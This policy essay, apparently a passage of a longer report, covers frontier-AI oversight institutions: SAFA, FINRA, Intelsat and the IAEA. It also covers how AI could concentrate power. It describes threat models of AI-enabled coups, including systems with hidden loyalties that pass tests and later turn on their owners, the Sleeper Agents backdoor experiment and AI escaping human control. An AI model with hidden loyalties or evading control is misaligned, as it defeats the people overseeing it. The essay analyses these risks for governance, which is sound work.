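Only Hassabis's proposed body has come close to existing, though in a version without the government. He published the proposal in July 2026 as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, about a month before release. Once the tests were shown to work, developers could be required to pass them before distributing a model in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end",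 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The White House considered a similar plan but told the companies to find a consensus within the industry first. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news summary, says that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been talking with each other. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead with a safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

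According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. It would also set the qualifications for auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to, because they shared the industry's doubts about the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

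The group discussed people from both American parties. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a list for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano. The group hadn't approached everyone on these lists.

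A politically balanced leadership would make it harder for one party to control SAFA, but it is little evidence that SAFA would be independent of the three companies that drew up the lists. Few people know enough to supervise OpenAI well. Christiano is one of them, but he already sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing center, so he could end up helping to supervise OpenAI from three positions at once.

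Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They might still have to meet SAFA standards later that they hadn't helped write. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Even honest standards can put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million.

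Gomez said he objected only to who wrote the guardrails, not to having them, and Cohere's later conduct fits that. In November it joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments had also signed.

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's planners have not set out any enforcement powers. Until they do, SAFA could only advise.

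### How FINRA works, and what the SEC adds

FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for securities firms and examines the firms. It can fine, suspend or expel firms and individuals that break the rules, and expulsion can end a broker's career. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join, so the roughly 3,000 members can't escape FINRA's rules without leaving the business.

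A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stands above it and has several powers over it:

- FINRA must file changes to its rules with the SEC, which can reject them or write its own.
- Anyone whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.
- The SEC inspects FINRA and can remove its directors or cancel its registration.

FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry members. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this protection can weaken through "composition drift", as the public members develop their own conflicts of interest.

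FINRA has many critics, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG works for lawyers who sue brokers, so it has a reason to look for such firms, but zero is still hard to defend. The SEC also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud until he confessed in 2008, despite receiving repeated warnings about his investment business and investigating it more than once.

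SAFA would copy FINRA's industry funding but have no equivalent of the SEC. The most immediate difference is that a developer could resign over a finding it disliked. If three companies split a $300 million budget equally, one resignation would cost SAFA a third of its funding. FINRA would lose about 0.03% of its funding if one member left, assuming all members paid equal shares.

American law also restricts what private bodies may do to their rivals. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections with a Texas dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC then had no power to review the decision. If SAFA persuaded cloud providers to refuse service to a developer that failed its tests, the developer might bring a similar case.

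The Constitution also limits what a private body can decide alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, because it thought that leaving the decision to FINRA was probably unconstitutional. An AI body whose tests were compulsory would therefore need a public regulator above it. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities laws, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to give a regulator similar authority over the AI body.

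Industries have sometimes policed themselves well. American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty, and shut the plant. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing report, and the company's two top executives left.

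AI developers have a similar reason to fear one another's accidents. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure works much better when a regulator can close a plant.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can act

There are other plans for outside checks besides SAFA. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-level access, which could let them see a training plan months before an ordinary auditor would. But these evaluators would lack the independent funding and the power to stop things that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Nguyen and colleagues say companies currently grant access to their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A company that can end the arrangement after an awkward finding has considerable influence over the evaluator, even if it makes no threats. Nguyen and colleagues propose contracts that bind a company to several years of both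 funding and access, so it can't quietly withdraw either.

The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, adds auditors. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable that the signatories agreed in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each would also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January 2027. Each company would therefore choose its own auditor, and bad news would go mainly to its own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board.

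California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a public enforcer but does not require developers to undergo audits or use outside evaluators. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

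The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. The attorney general can't use the act to block a release. A company that published a weak framework and followed it could release a dangerous model without breaking the act's rules.

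Australia plans to go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's November announcement that it would legislate for a new regulator with "significant penalties". To operate there, frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The announcement came with the findings of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. There is no draft law yet, so it is unclear who would choose the evaluators.

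| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, using its own examiners | Brokers, through compulsory fees | FINRA, then the SEC and the courts |
| SAFA | Undecided; SAFA would set auditors' qualifications | Mostly the developers, under Hassabis's plan | The developer, unless SAFA gains powers |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | No independent fund | The developer |
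| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's managers and board |
| California's 2025 act | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The attorney general, for breaches of the act |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | Undecided | A public regulator |

There is good evidence that the middle columns matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

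The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment. It also relied on a regulator who received the reports and could punish polluters. A second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which would make a biased evaluator harder to catch.

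Under their own remedy, money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would do the evaluations. A developer could still influence the process by lending its engineers, but it couldn't threaten to cut off funding for the people who decide what "safe" means.

### Oversight by several governments

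A regulator in Washington can be independent of the companies and still do whatever the president wants. Joint oversight by several elected governments, which Amodei prefers, would also address that weakness. Foreign governments have little reason to trust a regulator in Washington either. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats on it for allied governments and public interest groups.

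Altman's model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, shows what governments can achieve together without giving up much control. Its member states fund it, and it employs its own inspectors, although a country can refuse to admit particular individuals. If the agency finds that a country has broken its commitments, its 35-member board can report the matter to the UN Security Council. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran. Any of the Council's five permanent members could then have blocked sanctions. A permanent member could also veto sanctions against itself, so the inspectors could embarrass it but the Council could not punish it. An AI agency with the same design would have this problem with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

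Governments have started with looser agreements. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists ten companies and six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) behind the Paris call. The companies promised to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, but it isn't clear how anyone would enforce these promises. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Because Bahrain did, the signatories are not a group of elected governments in Amodei's sense.

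Britain wants something stronger, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement that leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes a more modest aim, a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

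Such a coalition could have some power over companies without the US government's help, because developers want to sell in its members' markets. Kahn observes that many countries already rely on the American drug regulator's judgement, so one strict authority can set a standard for others. But market access gives no control over a model that a government builds for its own army and never sells.

### How Intelsat turned money into votes

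Some researchers want allied governments to own the most advanced AI, not just inspect it. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, the research group behind the paper on AI-enabled coups, suggest Intelsat as a precedent. The United States and its allies created this consortium in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Earlier proposals were usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill chose Intelsat because they think advanced AI would be mainly a commercial technology.

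Intelsat's members received votes in proportion to the capital they put in. Of the 100 votes in the original agreement, the United States had 61, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Western Europe as a whole had 30.5. Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5.

The agreement required major decisions to receive at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. While the United States held 61 votes, a major decision needed 73.5, so the United States could not pass one alone, as it could have under a simple majority.

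| Members in favour | Votes | Enough for a major decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No |
| United States, Britain and Canada | 73.15 | No |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes |

The United States had a veto because the other members together could not reach the required 73.5 votes. Western Europe also had one if it stayed united, since everyone else together had only 69.5 votes. No European country had a veto alone. Britain, with 8.4% of the votes, could block a decision only if others with more than 18 votes joined it.

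On some questions, Europe's joint veto could only delay a decision. If the members failed to agree for 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes. The United States then needed 69.5 votes, exactly the total it could reach with Canada, Australia and Japan.

The members changed these rules in an agreement that took effect in 1973. Votes were now based on each member's use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of them. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. The United States therefore lost its veto, because a member with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second.

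Besides its voting share, the United States had influence through Comsat, the American company that held its votes and also managed the satellite system for the consortium in its early years. The other members depended on Comsat for technical information about the choices they were voting on, and complained that American firms won most of the contracts. The 1973 agreement gradually moved management to Intelsat's own staff. Members of an AI partnership would start out similarly dependent on American companies if an American developer trained the models and an American cloud company ran them.

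The allies could negotiate better terms partly because the United States needed them. A satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a ground station and paying callers at the other end. In AI, allies have leverage in the supply chain instead, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. That leverage would shrink if the United States learned to make those machines itself, so allies would do better to insist on their voting rights at the start.

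Intelsat also shows that a partnership of allies doesn't always end a race. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

### One project or joint supervision?

The main objection to a joint project is that it would concentrate power further. Several developers that now compete would become one organisation with one set of models. Anyone who took control of it, whether a president, a director or a group of engineers, would face no rival with comparable systems. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson count this danger as a serious drawback of merging the Western labs.

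A merger would still reduce some risks. Suppose there is an independent 5% chance at each of three companies that insiders try to use the models to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is about 14%, and merging the companies might cut it to 5%. But an attempt that two rivals could have resisted might succeed after a merger. Whether the merger makes people safer depends on how much those rivals would have helped stop it, which nobody knows.

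Defenders of a joint project reply that the realistic alternative may be a project under one government. They argue that a project run by several elected governments would have more legitimacy, and that the governments' officials would watch one another. The argument about scrutiny holds if the officials see different evidence. If four partner governments each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a secret misuse, the chance that at least one noticed would be 76%. If all four relied on the same records from the host country, that chance could be as low as 30%.

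Partners who notice a problem may also be unable to stop it. Under Intelsat's original rules, the partners' 39 votes let them refuse to approve something new, but not order the Americans to halt something already under way. A joint project would protect its partners better if it required their consent again at fixed intervals, for instance before each large training run. Deadlock would then stop the project rather than let it continue. The host could still seize the computers, but it would have to break the agreement openly.

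The claim to legitimacy is weaker. The G7 countries have only about a tenth of the world's population, so a project under their control would bind billions of people who cannot vote in any of them. A global citizens' assembly is meant to fill that gap. An elected government can also become undemocratic. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of democratic values, but only after all the other national leaders agree that the breach exists. For several years, Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other from that procedure. A partnership for AI would need a rule that two members could not block in this way and that also applied to its largest member.

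Joint supervision of separate companies, which is closer to what Amodei suggested, keeps some of these benefits without the merger. Several governments could place inspectors in each developer and require their consent for the most dangerous steps, while the developers could still expose and resist one another. Governments could still use inspections to help their own companies or to steal from foreign ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The supervisors would need enough access to catch a dangerous model, but no single office should hold copies of every lab's models.

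## Would AI remove the conditions on which dispersed power rests?

An inspector who orders a developer to halt a training run relies on engineers to shut it down. If they refuse, a judge may order them to do it, and police may have to enforce that order. Several writers argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation, because a leader who can replace workers, officials and soldiers with machines no longer has to worry that people will refuse.

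### Dahl on violence and livelihoods

In *Polyarchy*, Dahl asked when a government would tolerate opponents it could try to suppress. He thought this depended on who controlled violence, through the army and police, and what he called socioeconomic sanctions, such as the power to take away someone's job, land or credit. Open competition for office is most likely where many groups have access to these means, or where neither the government nor its opponents can use them. It is least likely where the government alone has both.

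One of his examples was the traditional peasant society, where a few landowners held most of the land and could ruin or beat anyone who defied them. Another was the society of free farmers, such as early Canada or New Zealand, where families owned their land and were much harder to threaten. A country with a large army can still have competitive politics if its officers believe they should stay out of politics, which is one way to neutralise violence.

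Dahl argued that competitive politics is unlikely wherever a central authority directs the economy, even if the firms are privately owned. A company whose AI did most of a country's work would therefore worry him for the same reason as a government ministry in that position. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a similar point, quoted in Obsolete, that AI which needs huge capital investment is "anti-democratic" because economies of scale are anti-democratic.

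### Why rulers shared the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000) how ordinary people's ability to cause unrest led to their right to vote. In their model, a rich elite governs and the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite can calm them with higher wages or benefits, but once the threat passes, it has no reason to keep paying.

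Suppose a revolt would gain each worker $10 a year, and the elite can afford to pay each one at most $20 in any year. If workers can threaten a revolt every other year, the elite can pay them $20 in those years, which averages $10 a year, and they have no reason to rebel. If they can threaten one only every fifth year, the average falls to $4. They should then revolt while they can, unless the elite offers them something lasting, such as the vote, which the elite would need a coup to take back.

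Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well. It followed riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that European countries were more likely to widen the vote soon after revolutions nearby. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) instead argue that much of the British elite supported reform because they wanted politicians to spend less on patronage and more on public services such as clean water. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also does little to explain why women gained the vote.

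If their account is even partly right, people who can never threaten a revolt will get neither the $20 nor the vote. People who already have the vote are safer, but only as long as those in power would lose a lot by taking it away.

### The fast route

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), is about small groups deliberately seizing power. Such groups have always needed many helpers, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

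Madison's point about secrecy applies to plotters too. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI cuts the number needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could reduce the number of helpers needed to seize power, even in an established democracy, in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems they sell to others, including military robots that pass every test and later turn on their owners. Or a few people with sole access to the best models could use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponent.

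No one has staged a coup like this, so the evidence concerns single steps. The most relevant experiment on hidden loyalties is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour. However, helping to run a coup without anyone noticing would be much harder for a model than inserting a flaw on cue.

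Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose own argument is about a slower process than a coup, are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. They point out in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that fewer people would have to go along with a coup, but that a government could also write an AI army's permissions into its code, where they might hold better than the social norms that restrain officers. Which effect is larger would depend on who writes the permissions. A president who could change them alone would have less to fear from his army than any president does now.

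### The slow route

Power could also concentrate gradually, without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more. Every modern state so far has depended on people's work.

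On one account, states depend on their people in three ways. They live largely on taxes from people's work, so they gain when those people are educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who may disobey, and whose families live among the population they would have to repress. And they need officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. Each step would look sensible at the time, because AI would cost less or work faster, and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals.

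A hypothetical budget shows how the incentive could change. A government could save $10 billion by cutting schools, but the cut would eventually reduce the taxes it collects on people's work by 15%. If those taxes bring in $80 billion, the cut costs $12 billion and isn't worth making. If AI companies now pay most of the taxes and people's work brings in only $20 billion, the cut costs $3 billion and the government comes out $7 billion ahead.

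Elections could continue, but the politicians who won them would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. An oversight board could keep all its seats but be unable to understand what the systems did.

Drago and Laine describe a similar process, but they expect the few people who control capital, land, energy and AI to stay in charge, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to the AI systems themselves, leaving even the rich and politicians with little control.

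| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, a small group | No one has to |
| What does it require? | AI that obeys the group | Taxes and work that come mostly from AI |
| What happens to elections? | The group cancels, rigs or ignores them | They go on but decide less |
| What might people notice? | Secret access, hidden loyalties | A falling share of income and decisions |

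The routes could also combine. A population that the state no longer needs as workers or soldiers could do much less to resist a coup.

### What oil states show

Both accounts of the slow route rely on a comparison with rentier states, which fund themselves from a resource such as oil instead of taxes. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' budgets start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

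Michael Ross's landmark study "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can confuse cause and effect. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that a rise in oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and kept much more of the profit.

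Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf states distort the figures through survivorship bias, since the sample includes only the cases that lasted, and they find no curse after correcting for it. Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia did so after long dictatorships. In some regions oil may even have helped new democracies last. After two decades of research, the claim that oil income generally destroys democracy looks much weaker than it did in 2001.

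The narrower claim that democracy can survive oil wealth where it is already established has better support. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

How well an autocrat treats his people seems to depend on how much he fears them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers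 to build a welfare state. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson would predict. Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to protect anyone from a state with autonomous drones and AI surveillance.

The comparison between AI and rentier states is loose. Hossein Mahdavy, who introduced the idea of the rentier state in 1970, had in mind foreign payments that went straight to the government, as Smith and Waldner explain. Money from AI goes to private companies first, so a government has to tax it, much as the United States taxed private oil companies while remaining a democracy. A state that nationalised its AI developers would fit Mahdavy's idea better.

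The other difference makes AI look more dangerous than oil. Every oil state has still needed people to staff its army, police, courts and ministries. Norway's institutions survived oil money while the government depended on Norwegians for nearly everything else. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, but not about whether they would survive if the state stopped needing people at all.

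### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that elections and courts depend on more than rulers' fear of revolt. Officials obey a judge partly from habit and partly because they expect everyone else to obey. Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, and they regard democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse. But a court order has force only if someone carries it out, and if AI systems do the government's work, those systems have to comply. They might do so more reliably than frightened or ambitious officials, which is why the rules they follow matter so much.

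Kulveit and colleagues answer a related objection, that the state, the economy and culture will keep each other in check. They argue that the influence between them can also be harmful, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Using a healthy institution to fix a failing one can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would be less poor, but the government could threaten to stop the payments. In Dahl's terms, this would be an economic sanction that only the government controls.

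Other critics question the forecast itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios, including the one in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while AI still needs many people to supervise and repair it, those people can still refuse to cooperate. This objection is stronger against the slow route than the fast one, because a small group might need AI for only a few crucial jobs, while a state that can ignore its citizens needs AI for most jobs.

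AI capabilities may also spread, as Zuckerberg hopes. Drago and Laine expect several AI powers to emerge, because they think progress will be too slow for the leader to pull far ahead. They mention an encouraging precedent from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm a large part of the population, and power became less centralised.

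The effect of spreading AI capability depends on who receives it. Ten governments with equally good AI might deter one another while each ignored its own citizens. Ten companies in one country might expose a coup by another company, but all of them could still replace their workers with AI. Giving capable AI to the public would be most like arming people with iron weapons, though only if they could also get enough computing power to use it.

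The most hopeful reply is that AI could greatly reduce the work of oversight. An auditor who spent one minute on each of a million messages between a company's AI agents would need about nine years of full-time work to read them all. If another AI system picked out the most suspicious 1%, the auditor could read those in about a month. But the auditor would have to trust that system, and if the company under audit had supplied it, the company might in effect choose what the auditor saw.

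### Remedies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to stop any small group from having sole control of the most capable AI systems. They propose sharing access among several institutions, so that a legislature or court could use AI as good as the executive's. Governments would buy AI for critical jobs from several independent suppliers, which would make secret loyalties in one supplier's AI less dangerous. Developers would publish the rules their systems follow, forbid the systems from helping anyone to seize power, and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties.

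Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders object to any that favour the company's leaders. But the document doesn't show whether the company trained its model to follow them, or whether an internal version follows different rules, so publication is of limited use without audits. Sharing access also gives spies more targets.

The remedies for the slow route are vaguer. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions. They would also limit AI's influence, strengthen people's control over important institutions, and study how to keep whole societies aligned with what people want. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

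Drago and Laine place more weight on technology. They favour inventions that make people more useful over inventions that replace them, so that powerful organisations still have a reason to invest in people. *The Intelligence Curse* also calls for making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful. However, a company gains from replacing expensive workers whether or not society does, so someone would have to fund technology that helps workers or restrict technology that replaces them. This would probably fall to a government, whose own incentives are part of the problem.

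In November 2026 the debate turned to whether AI companies plan to let AI systems make society's important decisions, which critics call "handoverism". Amodei denied wanting this. In a statement that Mowshowitz's newsletter prints in full, he says the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if AI makes better or faster decisions. He wants AI to help citizens find common ground while people make the decisions. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has said this consistently but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

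Two other responses in the same newsletter are more specific. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. That would give officials an early measure of how much a developer still needs its own researchers. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could keep control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but only if AI progressed more slowly than it does now, and he doesn't know a good way to impose a slower pace.

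A reader replying to Drago and Laine's series on the forum LessWrong argues that AI able to run the whole economy would already be capable enough to escape human control. If so, a president who replaced his soldiers with such systems would still risk disobedience. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it wouldn't protect the public from a reckless one.

### Who would enforce a council's vote?

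A vote binds a company only if someone can enforce it, and automation could change who can. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If AI had done most of their work, the threat would have been much weaker, and the board might have won. But automation would also help a chief executive who wanted to defy the board, because he would no longer need hundreds of people to take his side. The winner would probably be the side that controlled the computers and that the AI systems had instructions to obey.

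Rules about seats and majorities therefore need a means of enforcement. A council with the legal power to stop a training run could today count on some engineers to comply, and on a court to enforce the order if they didn't. At a heavily automated developer, the council would be safer with a contract that required the developer's cloud provider to suspend the computers on the council's order. The developer's AI systems could also have a published rule to stop work when the council ordered it, and outside auditors would test whether they followed it. The contract would not cover a company that owned its data centres, so such a company would need a different outside control, such as a licence that the state could withdraw.

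Better still, the computers could run on a permission that expires every month unless the council renews it, much as a joint project could need its partners' consent before each large training run. Council members could not use the power to renew it to direct the AI, but anyone who took control of the council could still threaten to shut the company down.

None of this would restrain a government that was willing to seize the computers and had machines that could do it. To guard against that, the council would need allies that the government still depended on, such as courts whose orders its AI systems obey, soldiers who can refuse orders, or other countries that supply its chips. These allies should insist on the controls before the government automates their work.
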